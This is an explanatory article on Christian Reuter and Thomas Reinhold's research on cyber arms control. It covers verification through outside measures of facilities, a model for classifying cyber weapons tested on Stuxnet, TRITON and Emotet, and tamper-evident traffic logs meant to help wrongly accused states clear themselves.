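# Christian Reuter and Thomas Reinhold on Cyber Arms Control and Verification

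## Why established arms control fits cyberspace badly

Arms control agreements between states limit the number, kind, spread or use of weapons, and they exist for nuclear, chemical, biological and some conventional arms. Cyber arms control is the attempt to agree similar limits on the software and techniques that armed forces and intelligence services use to attack computer systems. No comparable binding agreement exists for cyber weapons, a loose term for software built to cause harm through IT systems. Part of the reason is political rivalry, and the rest is technical. Inspectors' methods for checking compliance were developed for physical objects such as missiles, centrifuges and drums of chemicals, and they work badly on software because anyone can copy it in a second.

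Christian Reuter and Thomas Reinhold have worked on the technical side of this problem at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Reuter heads PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security), a research group in the university's computer science department. According to PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, Reinhold studied computer science and psychology and led a "Cyberpeace" campaign in 2015 for an association of German computer scientists. He was a research associate in Reuter's group from 2018 to 2024.

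Their joint work on the subject begins with three chapters, on cyber war, arms control and verification, in *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, a textbook Reuter edited in 2019. They revised all three for the 2024 edition, with Reinhold as first author throughout. Reinhold's doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), which Reuter supervised, reprints the 2019 versions and describes each author's contribution. Reinhold did most of the writing and analysis, and Reuter helped refine the argument and structure.

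### How inspectors check a treaty

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, give arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it comes, and to free money that would otherwise be spent on arms. They distinguish it from disarmament. Two states may agree on ceilings above what either owns, so that both can arm to a known level without fearing a secret buildup by the other. Agreements tend to start small. The test ban of 1963 still allowed underground nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars further states from acquiring nuclear weapons, came into force only in 1970. Agreements can also collapse, as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did when the United States and Russia both left it in 2019.

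Verification means checking in practice whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. No authority stands above sovereign states, so the parties must check on each other or appoint a body to do it. For nuclear material, that body is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under what the treaties call safeguards, its staff enter nuclear and research facilities, seal critical equipment, install cameras, count machines, take samples and measure radiation. They did this in Iran under the nuclear agreement that took effect in January 2016.

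The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 works in a similar way. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its members founded the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check compliance. A verification annex specifies who may inspect, what they may measure, and how they collect, handle and analyse samples. The inspectors visit industrial plants and laboratories, monitor the production of critical substances and look for prohibited delivery systems. In the summer of 2023 the organisation reported that the declared stockpiles had been destroyed. In both cases, inspectors can compare what they find, such as a count, a reading or the presence or absence of a listed substance in a sample, with a written rule.

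The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans a whole class of weapons but has no provisions for verification, and an attempt to add inspections through a protocol failed in 2001. Reinhold and Reuter judge the monitoring of the treaty insufficient.

Confidence-building measures are a less demanding approach, in which states voluntarily take steps such as sharing information to reduce mistrust. European governments developed them during the Cold War, when each side saw the other arming but had to guess why. Exchanging military doctrines and maintaining crisis hotlines reduced this uncertainty and sometimes helped make a treaty possible. Reinhold and Reuter see the same uncertainty in cyberspace today, where states cannot measure or compare one another's cyber tools, so each expects the worst and builds up its own.

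### Where, how many, how much, to whom

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, follow the peace researcher Götz Neuneck in reducing earlier treaties to four principles. A treaty can restrict where a weapon may be, limit how many a state may own, set a threshold for some measurable property, or control trade in the weapon and its parts.

Restrictions on where weapons may be placed depend on observation, such as aircraft and satellites photographing a zone where a treaty forbids certain missiles. A server also has a physical location and falls under a country's law, but its data can move to another country in moments, and cloud providers routinely split data across machines in different places. Even an inspector who reached the right server room would learn little, because the same hardware can run both permitted and prohibited software.

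Counting weapons doesn't work in cyberspace because software can be copied. A state that destroys a missile under supervision has one fewer, but when it deletes a file, nobody else can know how many copies remain. Searching for the copies is hardly practical either. Reinhold and Reuter point to hidden volumes, which are encrypted areas inside what looks like free disk space. Only insiders with the right software and password can find and open them.

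States also have a reason to refuse inspection. Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware, and on an exploit, the code or technique that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability or exploit that the product's maker does not yet know about. Reinhold and Reuter call such a tool a "one-shot weapon", since its first use reveals the flaw it depends on. Inspection risks revealing the flaw too. Unlike a missile, which inspectors can count without reducing its value, a zero-day may be worthless a day after a rival's inspectors see it.

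Trade controls work badly for IT because its goods are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear and chemical regimes handle dual-use goods by monitoring quantities and specialised equipment, but Reinhold and Reuter argue that IT goods are the same whether the buyer is a bank, a hospital or an army. Even offensive programs have legitimate uses. Security staff attack their own networks with penetration-testing tools to find weak points, so an inspector who finds such a tool has not proved hostile intent. Reinhold and Reuter allow one exception, custom software written solely for cyber attacks, which they expect to become more common as industry responds to military demand. But most attacks so far, including suspected state attacks, have used off-the-shelf tools.

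Reinhold and Reuter describe the features of cyberspace as unique, though they mention in passing that biological agents serve vaccine research as well as weapons programmes. Like software, pathogens can also be replicated, and a small sample is enough to rebuild a stock. Biological weapons therefore resemble cyber weapons more closely than Reinhold and Reuter suggest. The resemblance does not help the case for verification, because the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, has never had inspectors.

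Reuter and Reinhold would keep thresholds from established arms control. A state breaks a threshold rule by having or using too much of something, not merely by having it. This suits cyberspace, where almost everything is legal to own. Inspectors would only have to check whether a site stays below its limit, without deciding whether a given server is military.

### Measuring a facility from outside

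A threshold needs something to measure. Reinhold and Reuter look first for quantities that outsiders can read without altering a state's hardware or software, on the reasoning that governments will accept such checks more readily. They arrive at five:

- the electrical power available to the facility and the power it draws;
- the cooling capacity and the heat it produces;
- the network bandwidth and the volume of data that flows through it;
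- the number and capacity of its connections to outside networks;
- the number of staff it needs for maintenance.

All five measure a site's size and give a rough estimate of how much it can store or process. They are physically apparent and, in the authors' view, hard to disguise. Data centres already record most of them for their own operations, so the main addition would be tamper-proof storage for these records. Counting processors or disks would reveal more, but it would give foreign inspectors access to the systems themselves.

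The readings are most useful when compared over time, because a sudden rise in power, cooling and bandwidth suggests that someone has built something new. The American security company Mandiant used similar evidence in 2013, when it attributed a long run of attacks on US companies to a unit of the Chinese army. The growth of local bandwidth and infrastructure was one of several supporting clues, but it would not have been enough without the other traces on which the case mainly rested.

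Thresholds appealed to Reinhold and Reuter because compliance depends on the extent of use, but the five quantities indicate a site's size rather than its use. A site that draws a steady load may be processing tax returns or preparing an intrusion. Harm also doesn't rise in step with electricity consumption. A small team with ordinary computers and one good exploit could do more damage than a hall full of servers while using little electricity. Their own point about cloud computing raises another problem, because a state could stay below a limit by spreading the work over several sites or renting capacity from a commercial provider. They concede that the measures are coarse, and leave to future research how effective they are and how states could get round them. To see what a network is doing, they turn to records of its traffic, which reveal more but which states will be more reluctant to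 hand over.

A fixed limit on power supply goes out of date even as a measure of size, because hardware keeps doing more work per unit of energy. In a footnote, Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a facility with a ceiling of 10 kilowatts, which after several years would allow markedly more computing than when the parties signed. If efficiency doubled every three years, for example, the same 10 kilowatts would run four times the computation after six years, and the parties would have to cut the limit to 2.5 kilowatts to keep capacity at its original level. A treaty would therefore need a formula that lowers the ceiling on a schedule, or a body with the authority to lower it. Reinhold and Reuter ask for further work on adjustable thresholds but propose no such formula.

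### A domain that people made

Despite these difficulties, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) see one advantage for arms control in cyberspace. In *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, they describe it as a domain that humans define and control, whereas nobody can change the properties of air, sea or outer space by agreement. Committees such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, write the protocols of cyberspace and can rewrite them. Engineers could therefore, in principle, build in the transparency that verification lacks.

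Their qualification "at least in theory" matters, because their arms control chapter describes a dispute over who should do the rewriting. The present standards bodies do not represent the community of states, and attempts to move their work to a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union, have failed. Governments also disagree about what they would be regulating. Western states mean the technical infrastructure, while Russia and China also include the information that travels over it and a national right to control that information, which can amount to censorship. A redesign that made traffic easier to trace would therefore please some governments for reasons unrelated to peace. The five outside measures require no redesign. Because people made cyberspace, the obstacles are not laws of nature, but the chapter's concrete proposals do not depend on this argument.

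### Voluntary rules

The first political steps on which Reinhold and Reuter hope to build are voluntary. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended a set of non-binding norms, and the General Assembly called on members to be guided by them. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, intentionally damage critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, or interfere with other countries' computer emergency teams. It should also help to prevent the spread of malicious tools. The next group broke up in 2017 without consensus because its members could not agree on how international law governs a state's response to an attack. A later group reached consensus in 2021, as Reinhold and Reuter noted in 2023, although their 2024 chapter calls the 2015 group the last successful one.

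The Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States, adopted confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and 2016. Participating states name a contact point, update its details every year and report any change within thirty days. They also exchange information about threats, work towards common terms and set up fast channels for raising concerns at a political level. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that these measures concern the political conduct of states and do not cover military preparations. They still value the measures as a platform for dialogue that might lead to negotiations, but they give no example of a contact point that calmed a real incident.

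The UN process has since moved to a new forum, the Global Mechanism, which Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* dates to a General Assembly resolution of 5 December 2025 and describes as the first permanent UN structure for cybersecurity in the context of international security. It runs in five-year cycles with two week-long sessions a year, as Global Partners Digital (2026) explain. The opening meeting in March 2026 elected a chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, but ended without agreement on the provisional agenda or on co-facilitators, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. At the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*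 (2026) reports. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. The forum's mandate lists threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with weaker defences, but not verification.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

Between the two editions of the textbook, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave researchers their first open war of aggression with substantial military activity in cyberspace. Reinhold and Reuter assessed it in a German journal article in March 2023, and Reinhold's dissertation includes an English version. Earlier theories had ranged from cyber operations as a form of espionage to cyber operations as a replacement for troops, and the war fitted neither extreme well. Russia opened with an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network that disabled terminals in Ukraine and beyond and must have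 taken months to prepare, but the massive cyber campaign that many had expected did not follow.

The article explains this mainly by Russian planning. Moscow had counted on a short war and prepared little for a long one, a missile's effect is easier to predict than that of malicious code, and the invading troops relied on Ukrainian telephone networks. The article presents these explanations tentatively because they are inferred from public sources in the first year of the war. *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023), from the Berlin research institute SWP, also found that cyber operations had not yet achieved major strategic effects in reducing Ukraine's capacity to resist.

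Reinhold and Reuter expect armed forces to learn from Russia's mistakes and break into foreign systems in peacetime, so that they have access when a war starts and throughout it. That gives states a stronger motive to keep vulnerabilities secret instead of reporting them to manufacturers, which leaves civilian systems exposed as well. Existing norms address some of this conduct, but nobody can enforce them. Reinhold and Reuter see one possible common interest with Russia and China, the security of each country's own networks, but they expect it to weaken as both countries replace global products with national ones. They also want governments to look for ways to communicate with volunteer hackers, who joined both sides in this war. It is unclear whether these hackers count as combatants, and their attacks on one another can endanger civilian systems.

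Reinhold and Reuter now most want states to limit two practices, planting access in foreign networks and keeping security flaws secret. These practices barely affect a facility's power supply, bandwidth or payroll, so the five outside measures would largely miss them.

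## Telling a cyber weapon from other malicious software

An official deciding whether a company may sell a hacking tool abroad has to examine the tool itself before anyone has used it, because power readings and staff numbers don't show what a particular program can do. Reinhold and Reuter address this decision in *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, which appeared online in 2021 and in a journal issue in 2022. They ask how an authority could distinguish cyber weapons from the far larger amount of other malicious software, or malware, without relying on guesses about the attacker or knowledge of an attack.

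### Rival definitions

Most earlier definitions depend on intent or effect. In an influential 2012 article, Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney looked at what attackers intend to do and which targets they choose. The same year, Brown and Tullos placed cyber operations on a scale from quiet access through disruption to destruction, and called only tools used for destruction weapons. The best-known definition comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study of international law in cyberspace that independent experts wrote for a NATO research centre. This definition covers means of warfare capable, "by design, use, or intended use", of injuring or killing people or damaging or destroying objects.

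Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, object that such definitions can be applied only after a tool has been used, whereas a government has to decide about its manufacture, sale and stockpiling beforehand. Reinhold and Reuter agree, and add that any judgement of intent will reflect speculation and the political interests of whoever makes the judgement. This criticism is slightly unfair to the Tallinn Manual, since the words "by design" also cover a tool that nobody has used yet. However, the manual lacks a method for determining a tool's capability from its code. Reinhold and Reuter later use the manual's wording as their criterion for the final verdict, changed so that only technical capability counts.

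Export control already had a definition that officials could apply before software was used. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, added an entry on "intrusion software". The software must be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. It must also extract data, alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. It doesn't have to cause damage. A spying program meets the definition, and a penetration-testing tool might too, but a program that only floods a server with requests until it fails might not. The definition therefore doesn't separate weapons from other intrusive software.

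Herr's *PrEP* (2014) instead divides malware into the three components its name stands for: propagation, exploits and payload. A propagation method carries the code to the target, for example by email or on a USB stick. Exploits let the code in and allow it to run. The payload produces the intended effect, such as copying passwords or wrecking a machine. In Herr's account, all malware has these three components, and a cyber weapon differs only in that its payload can destroy something, physically or digitally.

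Herr and Rosenzweig tested this division against American export law as it stood in 2015, when the Department of Commerce kept a list of dual-use goods and the Department of State kept a list of military goods. They concluded that propagation methods belong on neither list, because a network of hijacked computers is infrastructure rather than a product that someone ships. Exploits belong on the dual-use list, since criminals and security testers can use the same ones. Destructive payloads belong on the military list because they have no commercial use, since even security testers stop short of damaging a client's systems. Herr and Rosenzweig count deleting data as destruction, even if the victim can restore the data from a backup, but not stealing data, which they compare to stealing paper files.

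Reinhold and Reuter value this technical approach but object that Herr does not explain how to measure what a payload can do, and that a threshold of destructive effect brings the attacker's aims back into the assessment. The first objection is fair, and their own model is largely an attempt to answer it. The second is weaker, because an analyst can often see that a program deletes files without knowing why someone wrote it.

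### Sixteen parameters, seven indicators

The model copies the way governments already license sensitive exports. A manufacturer hands over technical details, and an authority compares them with agreed limits. Reinhold and Reuter noticed that security companies publish similar details about malware after an attack, including what the code can do, which vulnerabilities it uses and how far it resembles earlier samples. Most of those details exist before the attack too, so an authority with access to the code could assess them in advance. From the life of a weapon, from development to aftermath, they derive sixteen parameters:

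- **Production and storage (five):** a modular, long-lived design; code tailored to a selected target; testing in dedicated facilities; a way to update the means of entry while keeping the payload; and secure storage that prevents an accidental release.
- **Readiness (three):** the ability to pass through intermediate systems to the target; the ability to stay hidden for a long time and act later; and development towards strategic goals, including future conflicts.
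- **Operation (three):** human control over spread and activation; a "kill switch" or similar means of stopping both; and the ability to recognise unrelated systems and spare them.
- **Impact (three):** the time and options that a defender has to respond; the reliability and containment of the effect; and the tool's separation from any host system it needs.
- **Aftermath (two):** the risk that others will learn from the code or its vulnerabilities; and the duration, reach and precision of the effects, including harm to the attacker.

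The assessor answers each with "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown". The last answer is necessary because an applicant's documents will rarely be complete.

These answers contribute to seven indicators, most of which are scales. Propagation, for example, ranges from tailored to random, and the tool's autonomy ranges from human control to built-in rules. The other indicators cover how far people can intervene once the tool is running, what supporting infrastructure it needs, how unusual its means of entry are, the most its payload can do, and how well its makers guarded against unintended effects. Most parameters contribute to more than one indicator.

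The authority decides whether the software is a weapon by considering how many answers to the indicators are "yes" or "partially" and how they are distributed, without a fixed formula. Reinhold and Reuter have in mind bodies such as Germany's Federal Office of Economics and Export Control or the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Department of Commerce. They expect law and politics to influence the decision. They also expect states to set different thresholds as long as no binding international rule exists, so two authorities could agree on every answer and still classify the software differently.

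### Stuxnet, TRITON and Emotet

Reinhold and Reuter try the model on two programs they expect to be weapons and one they expect not to be. Stuxnet came to light in 2010 at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it wore out centrifuges by changing their speed. An earlier version could close valves and raise the pressure inside them. Stuxnet spread automatically, reached machines with no internet connection, and used several zero-days. It carried a description of one plant's industrial equipment and activated its payload only where it found a match.

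The second program, which analysts call TRISIS or TRITON, was discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It interfered with the safety system that shuts the plant down when a process becomes dangerous. Its operators worked manually inside the network, and the code was written for one type of safety controller.

Emotet, first detected in 2014, was malware that criminals ran as a business. It spread through mass emails with infected documents, and its operators probably earned most of their money by selling other criminals access to the infected computers. American authorities ranked it among the most costly and destructive malware affecting government and business. An international police operation took down its infrastructure in 2021.

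Reinhold and Reuter grade means of propagation, one of their indicators, on three parameters. Stuxnet gets "yes" for passing through intermediate systems, "partially" for strategic goals and "yes" for a stopping mechanism. They note that it spread until it reached a particular network, which puts it towards the tailored end of the scale. Emotet gets "partially", "no" and "no", and falls at the other end.

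Their results table lists most parameters several times, once under each indicator. Counting each parameter once gives the following totals:

| | Yes | Partially | No | Unknown | Grade varies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Cyber weapon |
| TRISIS/TRITON | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cyber weapon |
| Emotet | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Not a cyber weapon |

Emotet gets a "yes" only for its modular design. It differs from the other two mainly in that it was not tailored. It had no selected target, used known vulnerabilities in common office software, and contained nothing to limit its spread. Reinhold and Reuter compare it to vandalism.

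### How far the cases test the model

The gap between the cases is wide, but Reinhold and Reuter chose them to be far apart. They call the exercise an illustration and not a sufficient validation, and they consider it successful because its verdicts match the public view of each program. A harder test would use programs that experts disagree about and assessors who do not know the accepted answer.

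The evidence also depends on hindsight. Reinhold and Reuter say that they used only technical facts that an authority could have had beforehand, and left out the outcome and the attackers' intentions. But they took those facts from reports that analysts wrote after the attacks, knowing where the malware had turned up. For example, one Stuxnet report describes the control-room software that Stuxnet manipulated as apparently custom-made for the Natanz plant. An official with only the code would have seen a list of industrial components, and might not have known which plant they belonged to.

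The Stuxnet grades are also inconsistent. Reinhold and Reuter grade the program's ability to lie hidden and act later as "yes" under autonomy but "partially" under infrastructure. Their grades for strategic development, human control and containment of the effect also change from one indicator to another. They base the model's objectivity on asking whether the software has a specific capability, and that answer should not change with the indicator, even if a parameter could reasonably carry more weight under one than under another. They give the kill switch a "yes" throughout, although they note in one place that Stuxnet had no dedicated kill switch and in another that it had a faulty one. They report no second assessor, so nobody knows how often two trained officials would give the same answers.

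The model still depends partly on intent. Code alone doesn't show whether its makers developed it for strategic goals and future conflicts, so an assessor has to infer this from the choice of target, much as under the older definitions. Testing facilities and secure storage are facts about an organisation, which an exporter could document but an analyst of captured code can only presume. Stuxnet and TRITON are therefore graded "yes" for testing facilities, which the notes call probable, and "unknown" for storage.

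A more serious difficulty is that, under many of the parameters, careful design counts towards calling a program a weapon. Examples are a kill switch, human control, thorough testing and the ability to spare unrelated systems. This is defensible because armed forces want predictable tools, and an older definition by Sommer and Brown describes a weapon as directed force that spares the user and innocent third parties. But a developer could then make a product look less like a weapon by leaving out the safeguards.

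Reinhold and Reuter think that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, would presumably not count as a cyber weapon under the model, because it spread by itself and its makers built it to cause as much damage as possible. They record economic damage to industrial facilities in the United States. NotPetya would probably count under Herr's definition, since its payload disrupted the systems it reached. The model would exclude indiscriminate software, which is at least as great a concern as a precise tool for an agreement meant to protect civilians.

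The verdict on Emotet has a related weakness. The adapted Tallinn wording defines a cyber weapon as a tool with the technical capability to injure people or damage objects. Reinhold and Reuter accept that Emotet could cause damage and mention a reported case in which it overheated computers, yet their results table lists no actively harmful payload for it. They also treat harm done through other programs differently for TRITON and Emotet. TRITON disabled a safeguard, and much of the physical harm they attribute to it would have required another malicious program. Emotet regularly installed other programs, including ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. If harm done through another program counts for TRITON, it is hard to see why it should not count for Emotet. The deciding factor is targeting, which the adapted wording does not mention.

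Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that their list of parameters is not exhaustive, that dual-use features and missing information prevent sharp boundaries, and that the method works only where an authority has the legal right to demand code and documents. They present the model as an aid to deciding individual cases. They propose systematically studying past incidents, searching for borderline cases, and developing an algorithm that would give the answers numerical weights and set a threshold.

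Weights would make decisions easier to compare, but two problems would have to be fixed first. Three parameters (strategic goals, human control and the kill switch) feed three indicators each, so a simple sum would count them three times. A "yes" also does not always support calling a program a weapon. TRITON's only "no" means that the defender had almost no time or options to respond. This makes the program more dangerous, but a tally of positive answers would count it against calling TRITON a weapon.

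### Rules for tools or rules for actions

Two years after their model appeared online, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) published *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, a study that seems to reject the whole approach. They reviewed the literature and held ten online interviews in December 2021 and January 2022 with researchers and people involved in policy from Germany, the United States and Switzerland. The interviewers followed a flexible list of questions, transcribed and anonymised the answers, and sorted passages by theme. They took thirteen themes from the literature and added six while reading the transcripts.

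More than half of the experts named the lack of a definition of cyber weapons as an obstacle. Some thought the problem unsolvable, and one said that cyber weapons do not exist, only scripts, exploits and vulnerabilities. Another thought a definition was possible but extremely hard, because a technical specification hardly shows whether a program is good or bad. The experts also mentioned dual use and the intrusive inspections needed to verify a treaty. Technology changes quickly, and private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of the knowledge that arms control would require.

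Political will came up more prominently in the interviews than in the literature. Several experts said that governments are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them and do not want to give up an advantage that a rival might keep by cheating. Passages on politics and on definitions were much more frequent than those on any other topic.

Reinhold and colleagues conclude from this that neither controlling the weapon nor otherwise regulating the technology will work, and that states should prohibit certain actions instead. Such a rule would not need a definition of a cyber weapon and would not go out of date with each new program. One interviewee thought that states with cyber forces could realistically agree on which targets are acceptable. Helene Pleil, the second author, repeated the conclusion in *Computer Weekly*'s "Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?" (2024).

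Ten interviews can show which objections experts raise, but not how common each view is, and Reinhold and colleagues do not claim a consensus. They also acknowledge that most interviewees were political scientists, that all came from the Global North, and that some had written the literature that the study reviews, so the interviews do not independently confirm it. They add that no second person checked the coding and that all the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

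The questions may also have influenced the answers. According to the appendix to the study by Reinhold and colleagues, the interviews also served a second project, a comparison with chemical weapons. The interviewers described the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, under which a chemical's purpose determines whether it is a weapon, and asked whether a cyber agreement could adopt something similar. One expert's phrase "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation" comes from an answer about that treaty. The published questions do not mention the assessment model, so the interviews do not show what the experts thought of its parameters.

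In his dissertation, Reinhold suspects that limited technical knowledge may have led some of the experts to misjudge what is feasible. He gives the example of the belief that nobody can define cyber weapons, and presents the model as an answer to it. His point about definitions is reasonable, but it does not address the experts' objections about inspection and political will, because even a perfect definition would not persuade a government to show its code to a rival.

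The study therefore seriously weakens the case for basing a treaty on state arsenals on the model, but it weakens the case for using the model in export licensing much less. A company that wants a licence has a reason to submit its code, and an official of its own government reads it. This requires no foreign inspector, and states need not agree on a common threshold. Reinhold and Reuter also describe this use in the most detail. A ban on actions cannot replace the model here, because licensing officials have to decide before there is any action to judge.

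Within licensing, however, the model would cover only what companies sell across borders. Tools that an army or intelligence service builds for itself need no export licence. Companies can also sell parts separately, and Herr and Rosenzweig describe exploits as the component most like a commodity, with quoted prices of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. An exploit without a payload has no target-specific effect for an official to grade, so most of the sixteen answers would be "no" or "unknown". Herr's division suits such sales better because it treats exploits as dual-use goods in their own right.

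Rules on actions have a different weakness, since they work only if other states can establish who carried out the forbidden act. Reinhold and colleagues accept that such an agreement would need a reliable and independent way to do this. One of their interviewees made the same objection to the purpose criterion, saying it cannot work unless someone can identify the perpetrators.

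## Two systems for states that do not trust each other

Attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack, takes time, and a government under attack may have to respond before it has an answer. In *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts*, Reinhold and Reuter (2023) therefore ask how a wrongly accused state can credibly show that it was not involved. As with their textbook chapters, Reinhold wrote the article and Reuter helped to refine it.

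### Why the trail of an attack is ambiguous

Every device on the internet needs an address to receive data. However, the address that the victim of an attack sees often belongs to a gateway, the server that connects a whole network to the outside world. Gateways commonly replace the addresses of individual machines with their own, so the victim can find the network but not the computer. Even finding the computer would not be enough to identify the attacker, who may have taken over someone else's machine. Reinhold and Reuter give the hypothetical example of an attack launched from a hospital's machines.

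Attackers usually work through a series of hijacked or rented servers, often in several countries. Investigators need each country's cooperation to trace the attack, and the records may no longer exist. Attackers can also plant clues that point to someone else.

Governments fill the gaps with intelligence and political judgement. Reinhold and Sven Herpig note in a 2018 chapter, reprinted in Reinhold's dissertation, that a government can seldom publish its intelligence without exposing how it obtained it. Political judgement starts with who gains from the attack, or from someone else being blamed for it. When there is little other evidence, suspicion tends to fall on a known enemy.

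### The wrong suspect in Saudi Arabia

One of the two cases behind the proposal is the TRITON attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in August 2017. According to Reinhold and Reuter, investigators blamed Iran because of earlier incidents and the hostility between Iran and Saudi Arabia, although China, Russia and Israel were also capable of the attack. Saudi Arabia feared a second attempt and had to decide quickly how to respond, but it had few official channels to Tehran after the 2016 attack on its embassy there.

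The other case is the December 2015 attack that cut off power to up to 230,000 people in Ukraine for one to six hours. Russian hackers were immediately suspected because of the location of the attackers' internet addresses. Reinhold and Reuter argue that addresses alone cannot establish that Russian hackers were responsible, but they do not claim the suspicion was wrong.

In the Saudi case, later evidence pointed away from Iran. In October 2018 the security company FireEye linked the intrusion to a state research institute in Moscow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Russian Institute Linked to TRITON*. Chemistry World reports that an internet address used at the institute was apparently also connected with the attack. The United States sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020. In March 2022, the U.S. Treasury accused the institute of developing the malware and extended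 the sanctions to its director, his deputy and an employee, Evgeny Gladkikh (*Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War*, 2022). The American indictment of Gladkikh alleges hacking between May and September 2017, according to Hart Energy. These are one government's accusations, but they are much more specific than the early suspicion of Iran.

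Reinhold and Reuter mention none of this, although they revised their article in March 2023. A table of incidents in Reinhold's dissertation, from the same year, still lists Iran as the alleged attacker. Their description of the case is therefore out of date, but the later evidence supports their argument. If the American account is right, fourteen months passed between the attack and the first public link to Moscow, ample time to retaliate against the wrong country.

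### Records that could clear a state

Under the proposal by Reinhold and Reuter, a state's armed forces and intelligence services would record every connection between their networks and the outside world. They would store only metadata, not content: when each connection opened and closed, which addresses exchanged data, how much they exchanged and, where available, for what kind of application. They would log connections at the outermost gateways, through which all traffic enters or leaves. Most networks already log this data for security, so here too the main addition would be tamper-proof storage.

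Suppose that state B suffers an attack and traces it to a server in neutral state D, where the trail ends. B suspects A, its long-standing rival. A denies responsibility and hands over its records for the period of the attack, either to B or to a neutral body such as a UN institution. The examiners look for connections from A to either B's networks or the server in D. If A had controlled that server, they would expect traffic from A to D that matches the traffic from D to B in time and volume. If they find no such traffic, the records give some support to A's denial, but the attacker remains unknown.

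The records have to reach back to the start of the attack. Reinhold and Reuter suggest choosing the storage period using surveys of how long intruders go unnoticed. They cite Mandiant, whose worldwide average fell from 146 days in its 2016 report to 56 days for 2019. For Europe and the Middle East, the figure in the 2016 report was up to 469 days. A storage period equal to the average would be too short, because the records would miss the start of every attack that lasted longer than average.

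The system would sign each entry cryptographically and link it to the entries before it in a chain, so that tampering would be visible. Anyone who changed an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. The system would also store a digital fingerprint of the logging software and its rules, so that examiners could see whether someone had configured it to ignore certain connections. However, the accused state would own and run the whole system. If it also held the signing keys, it could replace the whole chain with a falsified one. Depositing the latest link with a neutral body every day would prevent this, but Reinhold and Reuter do not include this step.

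The records would stay secret until the state chose to release them. It could also shorten the addresses to identify only a network, not a machine, which would hide how many computers a military site has. Its other operations would be harder to hide. Records that clear state A of attacking state B might show that A was spying on a third country. Reinhold and Reuter reply that shortened addresses would hide part of this, and that A could still use the different traffic patterns to argue that it did not attack B. That may satisfy B, but it would not help A with the third country. The states with the most active cyber forces would therefore risk the most by taking part.

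### How much a clean record proves

State A could cheat by leaving a gateway out of the system. If state B's records contain a connection from A that is missing from A's records, comparing the two reveals the omission. If the connection passes through another state, D, this works only if D also supplies its records.

Proxies are a bigger problem, because a government can leave an attack to "patriotic" hackers with no official link to it, or run one from machines abroad. Reinhold and Reuter accept that no technical remedy exists. But they expect long operations to leave some trace in official networks, because such operations need planning and control. They also argue that a state caught lying would lose the credibility on which the system depends.

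The Saudi case shows why it matters which networks the system covers. The Moscow institute is a research centre, not a military command or an intelligence agency, although the U.S. Treasury says its leaders work directly with representatives of the defence ministry. If the American accusations are right, Russia could have handed over complete and accurate records from its armed forces and secret services that contained no trace of the attack.

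A clean record should reduce suspicion less if a guilty state could easily produce one. Suppose B thinks it 60 per cent likely that A is responsible, and that an innocent A would always have a clean record. If a guilty A would also have a clean record 70 per cent of the time, because it often uses proxies, the record lowers the probability of guilt only to 51 per cent. If a guilty A would have a clean record only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 13 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the system would do little for a state known to use proxies, even when that state is innocent.

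Anonymisation services such as Tor, which pass traffic through several servers to hide its origin, cause a different problem. Examiners could not follow a Tor connection to its destination, but they could see that it led into the Tor network. Reinhold and Reuter explain in their chapter on verification that this is possible because the entry servers are the network's weak spot. A state could therefore show that its official networks had no contact with Tor during the attack, unless its staff had been using Tor for an unrelated purpose at the time.

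Logging civilian networks too would close many of these gaps. Reinhold and Reuter rule it out because it would give governments a tool for censorship and watching their own citizens. They concede that a government might use the system as a pretext for surveillance anyway, but think such a government would find another pretext without it. The limit is sensible, but it lets a state avoid the system by working through civilians.

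Reinhold and Reuter present all this as a concept and have not built it. They suggest simulating how much storage different networks would need. If the system became part of a treaty, they would add inspections of the gateways by neutral third parties, modelled on those in the nuclear and chemical regimes.

### Finding the exploits that rivals share

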